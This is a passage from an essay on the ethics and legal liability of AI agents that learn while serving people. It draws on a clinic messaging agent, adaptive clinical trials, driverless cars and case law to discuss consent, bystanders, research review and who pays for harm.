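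The main counterargument is that AI systems can share what they learn. Every surgeon goes through the learning curve separately, and most of the surgeons in Sheetz and colleagues' study of robotic operations never came close to completing it. Suppose an AI system could learn gallbladder surgery with the same risks as a human beginner. By the deliberately high estimate given earlier, each new surgeon causes about 0.8 extra bile duct injuries in the first 50 operations. A thousand new surgeons would therefore cause about 800, while one AI system that learned on 50 patients and passed its skill on to 999 copies would cause about 0.8 in total.

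That benefit depends on starting with one copy. If all 1,000 operated for the first time on the same day, none could learn from the others, and their first 1,000 patients would suffer about 15 extra injuries. A company that releases a learning system everywhere at once therefore loses much of the advantage that might have justified letting it learn. The copies would also need some supervised practice in each new place, because a clinic in a mining town and one beside a university will get different messages, and doing well at one doesn't prove that an agent can handle the other.

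### How much independence is left

A sceptic may object that the conditions that make staged independence safe also remove most of the independence. In phase one, Doctronic's system issues nothing by itself, and physicians still do all the approving. The system may handle only medicines that another clinician has already prescribed, and it must give up any case that looks complicated. On this view, the pilots test a careful questionnaire and will not show whether an AI system can be trusted with medical judgment.

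This describes phase one fairly, but not the later phases. If the early rates held, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests in phase three. Physicians would check 36 to 72 of these, plus the 280 requests the system passed to them. About 650 to 680 patients would get their medicine without a physician looking at the renewal. That would save a great deal of work, and for routine medicines it may well be reasonable. The objection is a warning about the evidence, because good results from cases where a physician could still step in do not show how the system will do when nobody can.

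How much independence an operator can give an agent depends on the task. Within a few weeks, the clinic agent could reach L2 for moving appointments, since nurses see hundreds of examples and can repair the errors. The clinic could never collect enough emergency cases of its own to justify letting the agent spot them alone, so a nurse should keep reading those messages however well the agent does. The clinic can still let the agent alert a nurse or move a message to the top of the queue without asking anyone, because a false alarm takes up only a few minutes, but only a nurse should be able to decide that a message about chest pain can wait.

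## Who is exposed to the errors, and whether they agreed

Once the clinic agent moves appointments without waiting for a nurse's approval, some of its errors affect people before anyone has checked them. The clinic decided how many of these errors to accept, but the people affected usually had no say, and some don't know the agent exists.

### Listing everyone an error can reach

An operator can identify the people exposed to an agent's errors by imagining an error in each task and asking who would act on it, who would wait because of it, and who might be nearby. If the agent books two patients into one slot, the error affects the patient whom the receptionist sends home and the daughter who took the morning off to drive. If the agent wrongly tells a patient that it is safe to drive while taking a new tablet, the error puts everyone on the patient's route home at risk.

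Users work with the system, and the people served receive what it produces. Supervisors watch, approve or correct its work. A *bystander* is someone exposed to the system's errors who neither uses it nor agreed to it. The operator should ask the same four questions about each group.

| Person | What they gain | What they risk | Do they know? | Can they refuse and keep the service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
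| Doctor whose diary the agent fills (user) | Less paperwork | Wasted slots | Yes | Perhaps, if the clinic lets doctors keep their own diaries |
| Patient (person served) | A faster reply | A wrong slot or an overlooked emergency | Only if the clinic tells them | Only if a person would reply about as quickly |
| Nurse who checks the agent (supervisor) | Fewer routine messages | Blame for errors the nurse was supposed to catch | Yes | Rarely, because checking is part of the job |
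| Another driver on the patient's route (bystander) | Nothing directly | A crash with a drowsy patient | No | No |

Operators are most likely to fool themselves about whether people can refuse to use the agent. A clinic may tell patients that they can phone instead, but if the phone queue takes forty minutes, most patients cannot really refuse. The clinic can check by comparing how long patients wait with and without the agent.

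The list also helps to decide where the agent may experiment. The agent could try asking patients which days suit them, because the patients are almost the only people who could be worse off, and the clinic can tell them beforehand. Trying new wording for advice about medicines is harder to justify, because it may injure a driver who does not benefit from the experiment, does not know about it and cannot refuse it.

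### When learning counts as research

Doctors have long had to separate treating people from experimenting on them. *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote in 1979, is the main American statement of the difference. It defines *practice* as interventions designed solely to help an individual patient, with a reasonable expectation of success, and *research* as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to knowledge that applies beyond that patient. A researcher therefore has a second aim, which may conflict with the patient's interests, so somebody independent should review the plan.

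Trying something new isn't automatically research. If the agent offers a deaf patient a text chat instead of a phone call, it is changing its routine to suit that patient. If it asks a random 5% of patients which days they prefer, in order to compare the results with its usual method, it is doing research, even though each of those patients also gets an appointment. A system that varies its actions in order to learn is serving people and doing research at the same time, and in such cases the commission calls for review "if there is any element of research in an activity".

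Some bioethicists would treat nearly all continual learning in medical AI as research. They argue that a patient would usually get the same benefit from a frozen copy of the system, so the learning serves other people. They exempt devices that learn about one patient solely for that patient, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its wearer's seizures. On their view, hospitals would need ethical review and often consent before using most systems that learn on the job, and these requirements might make some systems too expensive to use.

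*How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) reports the physician Anthony Weiss's argument that it makes little sense to approve a changing system as a medical device, because it soon differs from the machine that the regulator approved. Weiss would treat it as another learning healthcare provider, supervised much as an attending physician supervises a resident.

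It seems reasonable to treat an agent's learning as supervised practice when it does what it believes is best and remembers a nurse's correction, and to review its deliberate exploration as research. No hospital convenes an ethics board each time a resident learns from a patient, but a resident who gave every twentieth patient a different drug to see what happened would certainly need ethics review. Reviewers could approve a whole class of harmless booking trials at once, because reviewing each one separately might take longer than running it.

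### Experiments that a system designs for itself

In an ordinary website experiment, an engineer writes two versions of a page and splits the visitors between them. In *autonomous experimentation*, an algorithm decides for each visitor whether to try an uncertain option. Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, were among the first to treat this as a separate ethical problem. They considered it urgent because such systems were moving into services that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. They also warned that some common safeguards might not work on these systems.

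In a talk on the paper, they applied the commission's three principles, interpreting respect for persons as protecting users' autonomy, beneficence as minimising users' risk, and justice as distributing risk fairly. The first two interpretations mention only users, so an operator who followed them literally could protect every patient who writes to the clinic but overlook the risk to the driver on the road.

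Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, studied fairness mathematically and found cases where a minority of users does worse because a majority uses the same learning system, despite the extra data the majority provides. Their example is a simplified version of a problem with driving directions that Bird and colleagues had raised.

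Suppose most drivers in a town can use only the north bridge, while a minority can use either bridge. The routing algorithm favours options whose results are uncertain, so that it can learn about them. The majority's trips soon provide plenty of data on the north bridge, so the algorithm keeps sending the minority over the south bridge, even if that is slightly slower. If it had served only the minority, its estimates for the two bridges would have been about equally uncertain, and it would have favoured the slower one less.

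In the worst cases, the minority's regret grows with the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users means about ten times the regret. It stays constant when the minority are the only users. In a slightly different town, the majority's data help the minority as much as they hurt it here. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of the two results, because it can't determine in time which town it is in.

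They also found that if users differ enough from one another in random ways, an algorithm that always picks the option that looks best learns nearly as well as any other, and the harm to the minority almost disappears. Nobody then has to accept an option that looks worse for the sake of later users. Without that variety, such an algorithm can get stuck, as the clinic agent did when it stopped asking patients about days. The clinic should therefore record its results separately for groups such as patients who write through an interpreter, or it may never notice that most of the exploration is done on them.

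In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) points out that many of these experiments escape review because the rules depend mostly on who runs and funds them. A university that tests a system on people usually needs approval, while a company running much the same test may need none. Mollen finds no meaningful difference that would justify this, and warns that researchers can avoid review by leaving the test to a private partner.

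### A trial that learned while it treated

In the early 1980s, doctors at the University of Michigan had a treatment that seemed to save most newborns with failing lungs. The treatment, extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), pumps the baby's blood through an artificial lung while the baby's own lungs rest. The doctors wanted proof that it worked, but were reluctant to withhold it from half the babies in a trial.

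In *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985) shifted the odds of assignment toward whichever treatment was doing better. They admitted only babies with at least an 80% risk of dying. Assigning a treatment worked like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back. The urn started with one ball for ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation) and one for conventional treatment. Each time a baby survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, the urn gained an ECMO ball. A death on ECMO or a survival on conventional treatment would have added a conventional ball.

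The first baby was assigned ECMO and survived. The second was assigned conventional treatment and died, so the odds that the next baby would get ECMO rose to three to one. The next eight babies were all assigned ECMO and survived, as did two more who received it after random assignment ended. In total, 11 babies lived and one died. An equal split would have given about half of them the treatment that seemed to be failing.

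But one baby is a very weak comparison group, and Ware (1989), in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*, reports that this baby was also the sickest in the study. The design made a group this small fairly likely. If every baby on ECMO survives and every baby on conventional treatment dies, the n-th baby has a 1/(n + 1) chance of conventional treatment, and the chance that at most one of the first ten gets it is about 36%. Bartlett and colleagues later thought they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have cut that chance to about 13%.

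Ware and colleagues in Boston were not convinced and ran a second trial. They split babies evenly at random between ECMO and conventional treatment until four in either group had died, then gave ECMO to all the rest. In the random phase, all nine babies who got ECMO survived, and four of the ten who got conventional treatment died. The Boston hospitals' own records showed that 11 of 13 similar babies had died, so without a control group the doctors would have overestimated how much ECMO helped. Critics replied that the earlier evidence was strong enough to make it wrong to withhold ECMO from the conventional group.

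Only a much larger British trial settled the question. In the *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996), 30 of 93 babies referred for ECMO died, compared with 54 of 92 who stayed on conventional treatment. The organisers stopped the trial early because ECMO's advantage was so clear. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, write that the poor quality of the American trials had slowed the spread of ECMO. By sparing babies in their own trial the worse treatment, the Michigan doctors may have left later babies exposed to it for longer.

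Few clinical trials shifted their odds this way over the next 20 years, according to Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, while a related method called Thompson sampling became very popular in machine learning. It picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is the best one. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 200 patients with one treatment that worked 25% of the time and another that worked 35%. Thompson sampling gave the worse treatment to over 20 more patients than the better one in about 14% of trials, compared with 7% for an even split. The urn rule from Michigan did so in 1% or fewer. A clinic that lets its agent shift the odds should first require a minimum number of tries for each option.

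The Michigan doctors asked for consent only from parents whose baby had been randomly assigned to ECMO, so nobody asked the parents of the baby assigned to conventional treatment whether chance should decide. The doctors reasoned that conventional treatment needed no special consent, and that a choice between treatments would confuse distraught parents and leave them feeling guilty if their baby died. A hospital review board approved this procedure.

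### Three grounds for exposing people

Individual consent is the most familiar ground for exposing people to errors. The commission divided it into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and suggested that people should be told whatever a reasonable volunteer would want to know before accepting a procedure that isn't necessary for their own care. For the booking trial, a clinic could write: "Our AI system is trying two ways of arranging appointments. One may take you an extra message. Reply NURSE at any time and a person will arrange yours just as quickly." Patients can read the purpose, the risk and how to opt out in a few seconds. A notice this short would leave out far too much for a resident's first operation or an agent that sorts emergencies.

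Consent is the best answer to the Kantian objection to letting trainees practise on patients, but it covers only the people who gave it. A patient who accepts the risk of a wrong answer about a tablet can't accept it on behalf of other drivers on the way home. If everyone on the road had to agree, one refusal would be enough to stop the system, and the same rule would also end human driving.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk unless something outweighs it. He argues that a greater total benefit is not enough to outweigh this right, because the people who benefit may not be the people at risk. On his account, the exposure is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, two people may endanger each other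 by driving to work because both are allowed to drive and both are better off than if neither could.

Justifying a risk by what the exposed person gets in return handles bystanders much better than consent does. If the same agent helps the other driver's own clinic answer faster, the small risk from somebody else's drowsiness may be part of a fair exchange. If the driver has no doctor at all, it is hard to see what the driver gets in return. But a company can claim a vague advantage for almost everyone, such as living in a society with better AI, so an operator who relies on this justification should have to name what each exposed group receives and when.

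A public body can decide on behalf of people whom nobody can ask, and unlike a bystander, it can also set conditions and withdraw permission. But a licence from an official doesn't mean that the public agreed. Utah's medical board learned of the prescription pilot only after the pilot had begun. Sometimes the public body is also the experimenter. Mollen describes how Amnesty International called on the Dutch government in 2020 to end police experiments in predicting crime, which had no comprehensive framework for oversight.

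These grounds work best together. The operator should get consent from the people it can ask. For bystanders, a public body that does not run or profit from the system should decide. That body can apply Hansson's test, which is more specific than checking whether total benefits exceed total harms.

### Driverless cars and people who did not choose them

A cyclist riding beside a driverless car is exposed to its errors and has no way to opt out. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which found that Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

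On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding traffic back. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, but its cars kept giving over half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

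One answer is that the lower injury rate justifies the new errors. Cyclists never agreed to share the road with human drivers either, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. Keeping the cars off the road until they make no strange mistakes would mean accepting the 82 extra crashes. Nobody can identify the people who would be hurt in those crashes, but their injuries matter as much as those of a construction worker whom a driverless car might hit.

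The opposite answer is that the 18 crashes may injure people who would have been safe among human drivers. Workers behind a row of cones rely on drivers to understand that the road is closed, and they have no experience of how a car will behave if it doesn't understand this. Total crashes can also fall while one group becomes less safe. Suppose pedestrians were the victims in 10 of the 100 crashes by human drivers and in 12 of the 18 crashes by self-driving cars. Total crashes would still fall by 82%, but pedestrians would be worse off so that people in cars could be safer. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator needs the results for each kind of road user.

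The lower average is a strong reason to allow the cars wherever no group of road users does worse. It doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, and an average over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence about how the cars handle freeway closures. California's decision fits this reasoning, since it removed the cars from the roads where the fault had appeared and left them where they were running well. The lower average also doesn't justify experiments in traffic. To justify those, Waymo would have to show that its cars learn something in traffic that they could not learn in simulation or on a closed track.

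Even a car that never crashes can shift risk onto bystanders. Stanford CIS, a university centre for internet law, points out that a robot car often has several reasonable routes, and one may be shorter but have more intersections. A fleet that tests side streets to find the fastest brings traffic to people who may never ride in its cars.

### Who gets the learner first

A company has to try a learning system somewhere first, and poor places are often the easiest to try it in. The commission recalls that in the 19th century, poor patients on hospital wards bore most of the burden of research, while private patients got most of the benefit. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor black men in the American South for four decades, continuing long after an effective treatment became widely available.

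Newer technology can follow the same pattern. Joh (2025) describes police use of algorithmic surveillance tools as uncontrolled experiments on people, often in low-income communities of colour. The tools often work poorly, yet police rely on them when stopping people. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) gives the example of trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people who need the payment can hardly refuse the scan.

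The reply is that places with few doctors have the most to gain, because patients there might otherwise have nobody to write to, whereas elsewhere nurses already read the messages. There is some evidence for this. In the trial of AI Consult at Penda Health in Kenya, clinicians with the tool made about 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. However, there was no clear difference in whether patients reported recovering, and clinicians still made every decision. The trial therefore supports giving such places a supervised assistant more than it supports letting a system experiment there.

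Keeping learning agents out of clinics in poor areas altogether would also do harm. An agent that has learned only from patients in a wealthy suburb may misread messages from people who describe pain differently or share one phone among a family, so some of its learning has to happen where those people live.

The commission asks whether researchers chose people for reasons connected with the problem being studied or because they were available and in no position to object. It also says that research should not unduly burden groups unlikely to benefit from the results. A company that wants to start in an understaffed clinic should therefore be able to explain what it can learn only there, and should commit to keeping the finished system available at a price the clinic can pay. For anything it could learn equally well elsewhere, it can choose trial clinics at random from both rich and poor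 areas. Meanwhile, the understaffed clinic can use the best frozen version, which gives its patients most of the benefit without exposing them first to each new mistake.

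## Who pays for the harm

A patient hurt because the clinic's agent was still learning has bills and lost wages, even if the clinic had good reasons to let it learn. Long before this problem arose with software, English courts had to decide who pays when a human beginner hurts someone.

### The learner driver and the junior doctor

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), Mr Nettleship agreed to teach his friend Mrs Weston to drive after checking that she had the right insurance. Will Malcomson's *Nettleship v Weston* recounts how she failed to straighten the wheel after a bend, mounted the kerb and hit a lamp post. Mr Nettleship broke his knee and sued. Mrs Weston argued that the court should expect less of a learner.

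The Court of Appeal disagreed. PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston 1971 (CA)* quotes Lord Justice Salmon, who held that a learner owes people on or near the road the skill of a competent and experienced driver. Lord Denning wrote that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". He accepted that Mrs Weston was not morally to blame, but thought the risk should fall on her because she had insurance. Lord Justice Megaw worried that if the standard varied, courts would also have to decide how much skill to expect of each young surgeon or newly qualified solicitor.

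The judges disagreed more about the instructor. Salmon thought a learner would normally owe less care to a supervisor who knows about the inexperience, and found for Mr Nettleship only because of the conversation about insurance. The majority halved the damages because the instructor and the learner had shared control of the car. Megaw would have awarded them in full. Australian courts followed something like Salmon's view from 1986 until 2008, when the High Court of Australia returned to the ordinary standard of care.

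Martin Wilsher was born very prematurely in an English hospital in 1978. A junior doctor put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, then asked a more senior doctor, the registrar, to check its position on an X-ray. The registrar missed the mistake too. As a result, the monitor gave oxygen readings that were too low, and staff gave the baby too much oxygen. He lost most of his sight.

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the majority in the Court of Appeal held that a doctor in a specialised baby unit must show the skill that the post requires, however recently the doctor arrived. Lord Justice Glidewell added that a beginner can often meet this standard by asking a senior for help. The junior had done so and was not negligent, but the registrar was. Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson dissented. He thought it wrong to blame doctors for lacking skill that they had taken the post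 to acquire, and suggested that the health authority might instead be directly liable for staffing the unit badly. Levy's *Wilsher revisited* explains that the House of Lords later set the award aside for a different reason. The family had not proved that the oxygen caused the damage, which had several other possible causes.

A later case at the same hospital applied the rule to a basic skill. *What can reasonably be expected of junior doctors* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2017) describes a one-year-old whose parents brought her in at five in the morning with a high temperature after they had seen her rolling her eyes. The junior doctor examined her carefully but never found out about the eye-rolling, and the child suffered brain damage from meningitis. The trial judge thought only a consultant would have got this information from the parents. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because any doctor in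 that post should be able to find out why parents have brought a child to hospital at that hour.

American courts have not settled on one standard of care for medical residents. In *Rush v Akron General Hospital* (1957), an Ohio court judged an intern by the skill of other interns. In *Jistarri v Nappi* (1988), a Pennsylvania court expected more of a resident than of a general practitioner, but less than of a fully trained specialist. In *Centman v Cobb* (1991), an Indiana court held first-year residents to the standard of fully licensed doctors. If a court applies a lower standard to the resident, the patient can still sue the attending physician for poor supervision.

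Beginners rarely pay these damages themselves. In England the hospital trust pays, and UK Human Rights Blog puts the cost of a single brain-damage case at many millions of pounds. In the US, a hospital is usually liable for the negligence of residents it employs, and accredited programmes must provide them with liability insurance. Other patients, insurers and taxpayers then bear the cost through premiums and budgets, so a young doctor can make a terrible mistake without going bankrupt.

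### Why the deployer should pay as if the system were competent

Nobody can sue the clinic agent, so the *Wilsher* judges' disagreement about blaming a beginner doesn't matter here. Both approaches hold the organisation that put the learner in the post responsible. By analogy, an agent that sorts messages alone does a triage nurse's job, and the clinic should answer for its work by a triage nurse's standard from the first day. If the agent only drafts replies for a nurse to check, the standard should be lower. The clinic therefore takes on more liability each time it gives the agent more independence, which is a good reason to do so slowly.

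A competent nurse will occasionally overlook a vague symptom without being negligent, and a patient harmed that way may get no compensation. But an AI agent that overlooks a clear mention of chest pain in the third line of a message has failed at something as basic as asking a child's parents why they came.

The main argument for making the deployer pay is that it gives the deployer a financial reason to prevent harm. Suppose a company can teach its agent a skill in a simulator for €50,000, or let it learn on live patients for free, causing one extra injury that costs the patient €200,000. If patients bear their own losses, the company saves €50,000 by using live patients. If it has to compensate them, the simulator is €150,000 cheaper. The company also keeps the income from what the agent learns, so it seems fair for it to pay for the harm caused during learning.

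The argument against making a company pay for all the harm is that it may collect only a little of the benefit. Suppose letting an agent learn under supervision on live cases would injure five patients, at a cost of €1 million, and prevent 50 similar injuries over the next decade. Competitors soon copy the improvement, so the company earns only €600,000 from it. The company would lose €400,000 by letting the agent learn, so it doesn't. As a result, 45 more people are injured than if the agent had learned.

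This could well happen, though the numbers may overstate the problem. Clinics already pay for some of their nurses' negligent errors, so they should be willing to pay more for a safer agent that saves them money. They will not pay for its full benefit, because many injured patients never claim. A government that wants the learning to go ahead could cover the €400,000 gap with a grant. Cancelling what the company owes the five injured patients would also close the gap, but those five people would then be funding an improvement that benefits everyone else.

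### The EU's rules for products that keep learning

From 9 December 2026, European law comes close to making developers pay in this way. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took every care. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December, a date corrected from 9 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The previous directive, from 1985, still covers older products.

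Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. Its manufacturer can be the AI developer, a company that sells somebody else's system under its own name, or a hospital that builds an agent for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts deciding this must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to an explanatory recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A developer also can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable error in a warning.

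Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. This would have been a strong defence for the developer of a learning agent, because any error the agent learns on the job arises after the sale. The new directive removes the defence when the defect comes from software the manufacturer controls, and a manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. The recitals explicitly mention machine-learning algorithms.

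A big enough change makes the agent legally a new product. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, the change must alter the agent's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. Remembering a doctor's leave would not qualify, but a booking agent teaching itself to give advice about symptoms probably would. The ten-year limit on claims would then start again. If the clinic made such a change outside the developer's control, it would become liable as the manufacturer.

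Patients will often need the developer's records to prove any of this. Once a patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, in an understandable form if necessary. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if proving it would be excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely. The patient does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer may rebut each presumption, so a clinic agent's log can help a careful developer as well as an injured patient.

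A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available. This defence is still awkward for a product that learns. A developer might argue it about a strange rule that the agent learned overnight. But the test also covers the whole period when the developer controlled the product, so the defence should weaken as soon as the rule appears in one clinic's logs. The defence also fits poorly with the recital about unexpected behaviour, and courts will have to reconcile the two. Covington (2025), in an overview updated in August 2026, lists Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries that planned to keep the defence, while Finland's draft left it out.

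The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss alone, so a patient who loses a day's pay because of a wrong booking gets nothing under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand, and contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's practice of making customers bear the losses its agent causes. Privacy breaches come under other laws.

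Each member state has to write these rules into its own law, and many are late. When Reed Smith checked in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and five countries, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany followed in October (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). A Swedish parliamentary committee has backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, more than three weeks after the deadline (Sveriges riksdag 2026, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*). As of 4 December, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Because the directive does not apply directly, patients in the late countries will probably have to rely on the old law for a while.

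The directive also leaves out harm that does not come from a defective product. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew the proposal. Members of the European Parliament split in October over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### The United States and Utah's agreements

The United States has no federal counterpart to the directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and judges have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim about a chatbot proceed, but that ruling does not bind other courts. A patient injured by an AI system may therefore first have to argue about which law applies. National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* (2026) reports that the White House has pressed for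 "minimally burdensome" AI rules.

Under an agreement with Utah, Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions, and the state's licensing division promises not to take enforcement action as long as the company keeps to the terms. An injured patient is not a party to the agreement, so the patient's right to sue for negligence appears to survive. National Law Review describes such agreements as "not quite a safe harbor from all liability", and Utah's statute allows them to include restitution to users.

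But a patient who keeps the right to sue may still recover nothing. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that Doctronic's terms of service disclaim liability for the system. American courts have often refused to enforce such waivers in medical care, following a 1963 California decision, *Tunkl v Regents*, but a patient who reads the disclaimer may never consult a lawyer. The EU directive makes any such term ineffective against an injured person. Utah could achieve the same result by requiring the company to accept liability and carry insurance as a condition of its permission.

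The patient also has to decide whom to sue. While a physician approves every renewal, the obvious target is the physician, who has a licence and malpractice insurance. Later in the pilot, the system makes the first decision alone, and a claim would have to focus on the company.

### How blame reaches the supervisor

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone.

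The board named the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about automation complacency. The company had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

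Uber paid Herzberg's family a settlement, so the consequences did not all fall on the driver, Vasquez. Vasquez was also at fault for not watching the road, which was the job. But Vasquez received the only criminal conviction, despite having the least control over the software, the delay and the staffing. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a partly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

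Clinicians expect the same to happen to them. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe medicines. Each read four cases in which an AI system issued a prescription and the patient had a serious reaction. They then rated how responsible the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient were, from 0 to 5. In two cases the system acted without asking anyone. In the other two it reported its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed with it.

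On average, respondents held the organisations more responsible than the individuals in all four cases. The difference was least clear when the system had reported low confidence and the clinician had approved the prescription anyway. Respondents gave patients the least responsibility in every case, although the patients had consented to the use of AI. In their comments, many worried that liability would fall on clinicians by default, and one wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated."

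These views come from people with a stake in the answer, most of them from one university-associated hospital system, and do not show how a court would rule. The researchers also did not test whether clinicians would still accept responsibility if they were rushed or barely knew the patient. Those are the conditions that matter in a clinic where one nurse checks 200 messages a day.

LaRocco and colleagues propose dividing responsibility by the kind of uncertainty involved. If the medical evidence supports two treatments about equally, and the clinician sees both and picks one, it makes sense for the clinician to be responsible for the choice. If the AI system had too little data on similar patients and failed to detect this, the developer should be responsible. This is a useful starting point, but it omits the health system, which decides how much time the clinician gets.

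The clinic can use planted errors to test whether blaming a nurse would be fair. Suppose its nurses catch 80% of them at the normal pace. A nurse who misses a real error of the same kind has then made a mistake that the clinic's nurses make about one time in five. The clinic chose that miss rate when it set the workload, so it should promise in writing to pay for such errors and not to discipline anyone for them, unless the nurse ignored messages or misses far more errors than colleagues do.

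Under the EU directive, if a defective agent and a careless nurse both contribute to an injury, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. The developer may try to recover some of the money from the clinic under national law, so their contract should settle beforehand who pays what.

### One claim under four remedies

A patient of the clinic writes to ask for a new inhaler and mentions in the third line that their chest feels tight. The agent has wrongly learned from earlier corrections that chest tightness means asthma, so it marks the message as routine. A nurse approves this after a few seconds. That night the patient has a heart attack, and the lasting damage costs €200,000 in care and lost earnings.

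Under *negligence*, the patient must prove that somebody fell below the required standard and that this caused the damage. The claim against the clinic is strong, because a competent triage nurse would have asked about the tightness. The claim against the developer is harder, because the patient must show careless design or testing. The patient must also show that prompt treatment would probably have saved the heart, and could lose on this point, as the Wilsher family did. If the lawyers put the overall chance of success at 60%, the clinic might offer about €120,000 to settle, perhaps after two years of arguing over what each party should have noticed.

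Under the EU directive, *strict liability* means the patient doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless. The patient sues the developer, obtains the agent's log and finds the rule. The developer cannot defend itself by saying that the rule appeared after the sale, or that the nurse should have caught it. It can still dispute the cause of the damage. It might also argue that an agent that misses five emergencies a year, where nurses missed eight, is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. That argument would be serious if the agent had misread an ambiguous sentence, but it seems weak when the agent applied a false medical rule to every similar message. If a court rejects it, the patient should get the full €200,000. The directive also lets courts treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, so patients at other clinics with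 the same agent may not have to prove the defect again.

*Compulsory insurance* makes sure that there is money to pay a claim, though it does not decide who is liable. The University of Cambridge's *Video Three Exploration*, a teaching note on *Nettleship*, explains that British drivers have had to insure against harming others since 1930, and that a body run by the insurers covers victims of uninsured drivers. For the clinic's patient, insurance matters most if the developer is a small company that the claim would bankrupt.

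Learning agents are harder to insure than cars because many agents can make the same mistake on the same day, which drivers seldom do. In the earlier example, a wrong rule shared by 1,000 clinics caused 20 errors a day. If two of those errors cause injuries like this one, the insurer owes €400,000 for each day that nobody notices. It would therefore have good reason to charge less for an agent that releases its lessons to a few clinics first. A flat premium would remove this incentive for developers to be careful, since they would pay the same either way.

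With a *no-fault fund*, the patient only has to show that the agent's handling of the message led to the injury. Sweden and New Zealand already insure people broadly against injury, and in New Zealand an injured person normally claims on that insurance instead of suing. A fund could pay the patient within months, on a fixed scale. At one such injury per million messages, the agents at 1,000 clinics would cause 50 injuries a year. At €200,000 each, the fund would need €10 million a year, or €0.20 a message, plus administrative costs.

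Developers may stop caring about injuries that a common fund pays for. The fund can prevent this by basing each developer's levy on its record, so that a developer whose agents cause five injuries per million messages pays €1 a message. Fairness between patients is a harder problem. A patient would still have to prove negligence if a tired nurse overlooked their heart attack, but the fund would pay without a dispute if the agent overlooked it. A fund for all avoidable medical injuries would treat both cases alike, but a country would have to reform much more than its AI law to create one.

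| Remedy | What the patient must prove | Who pays | How the patient may still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
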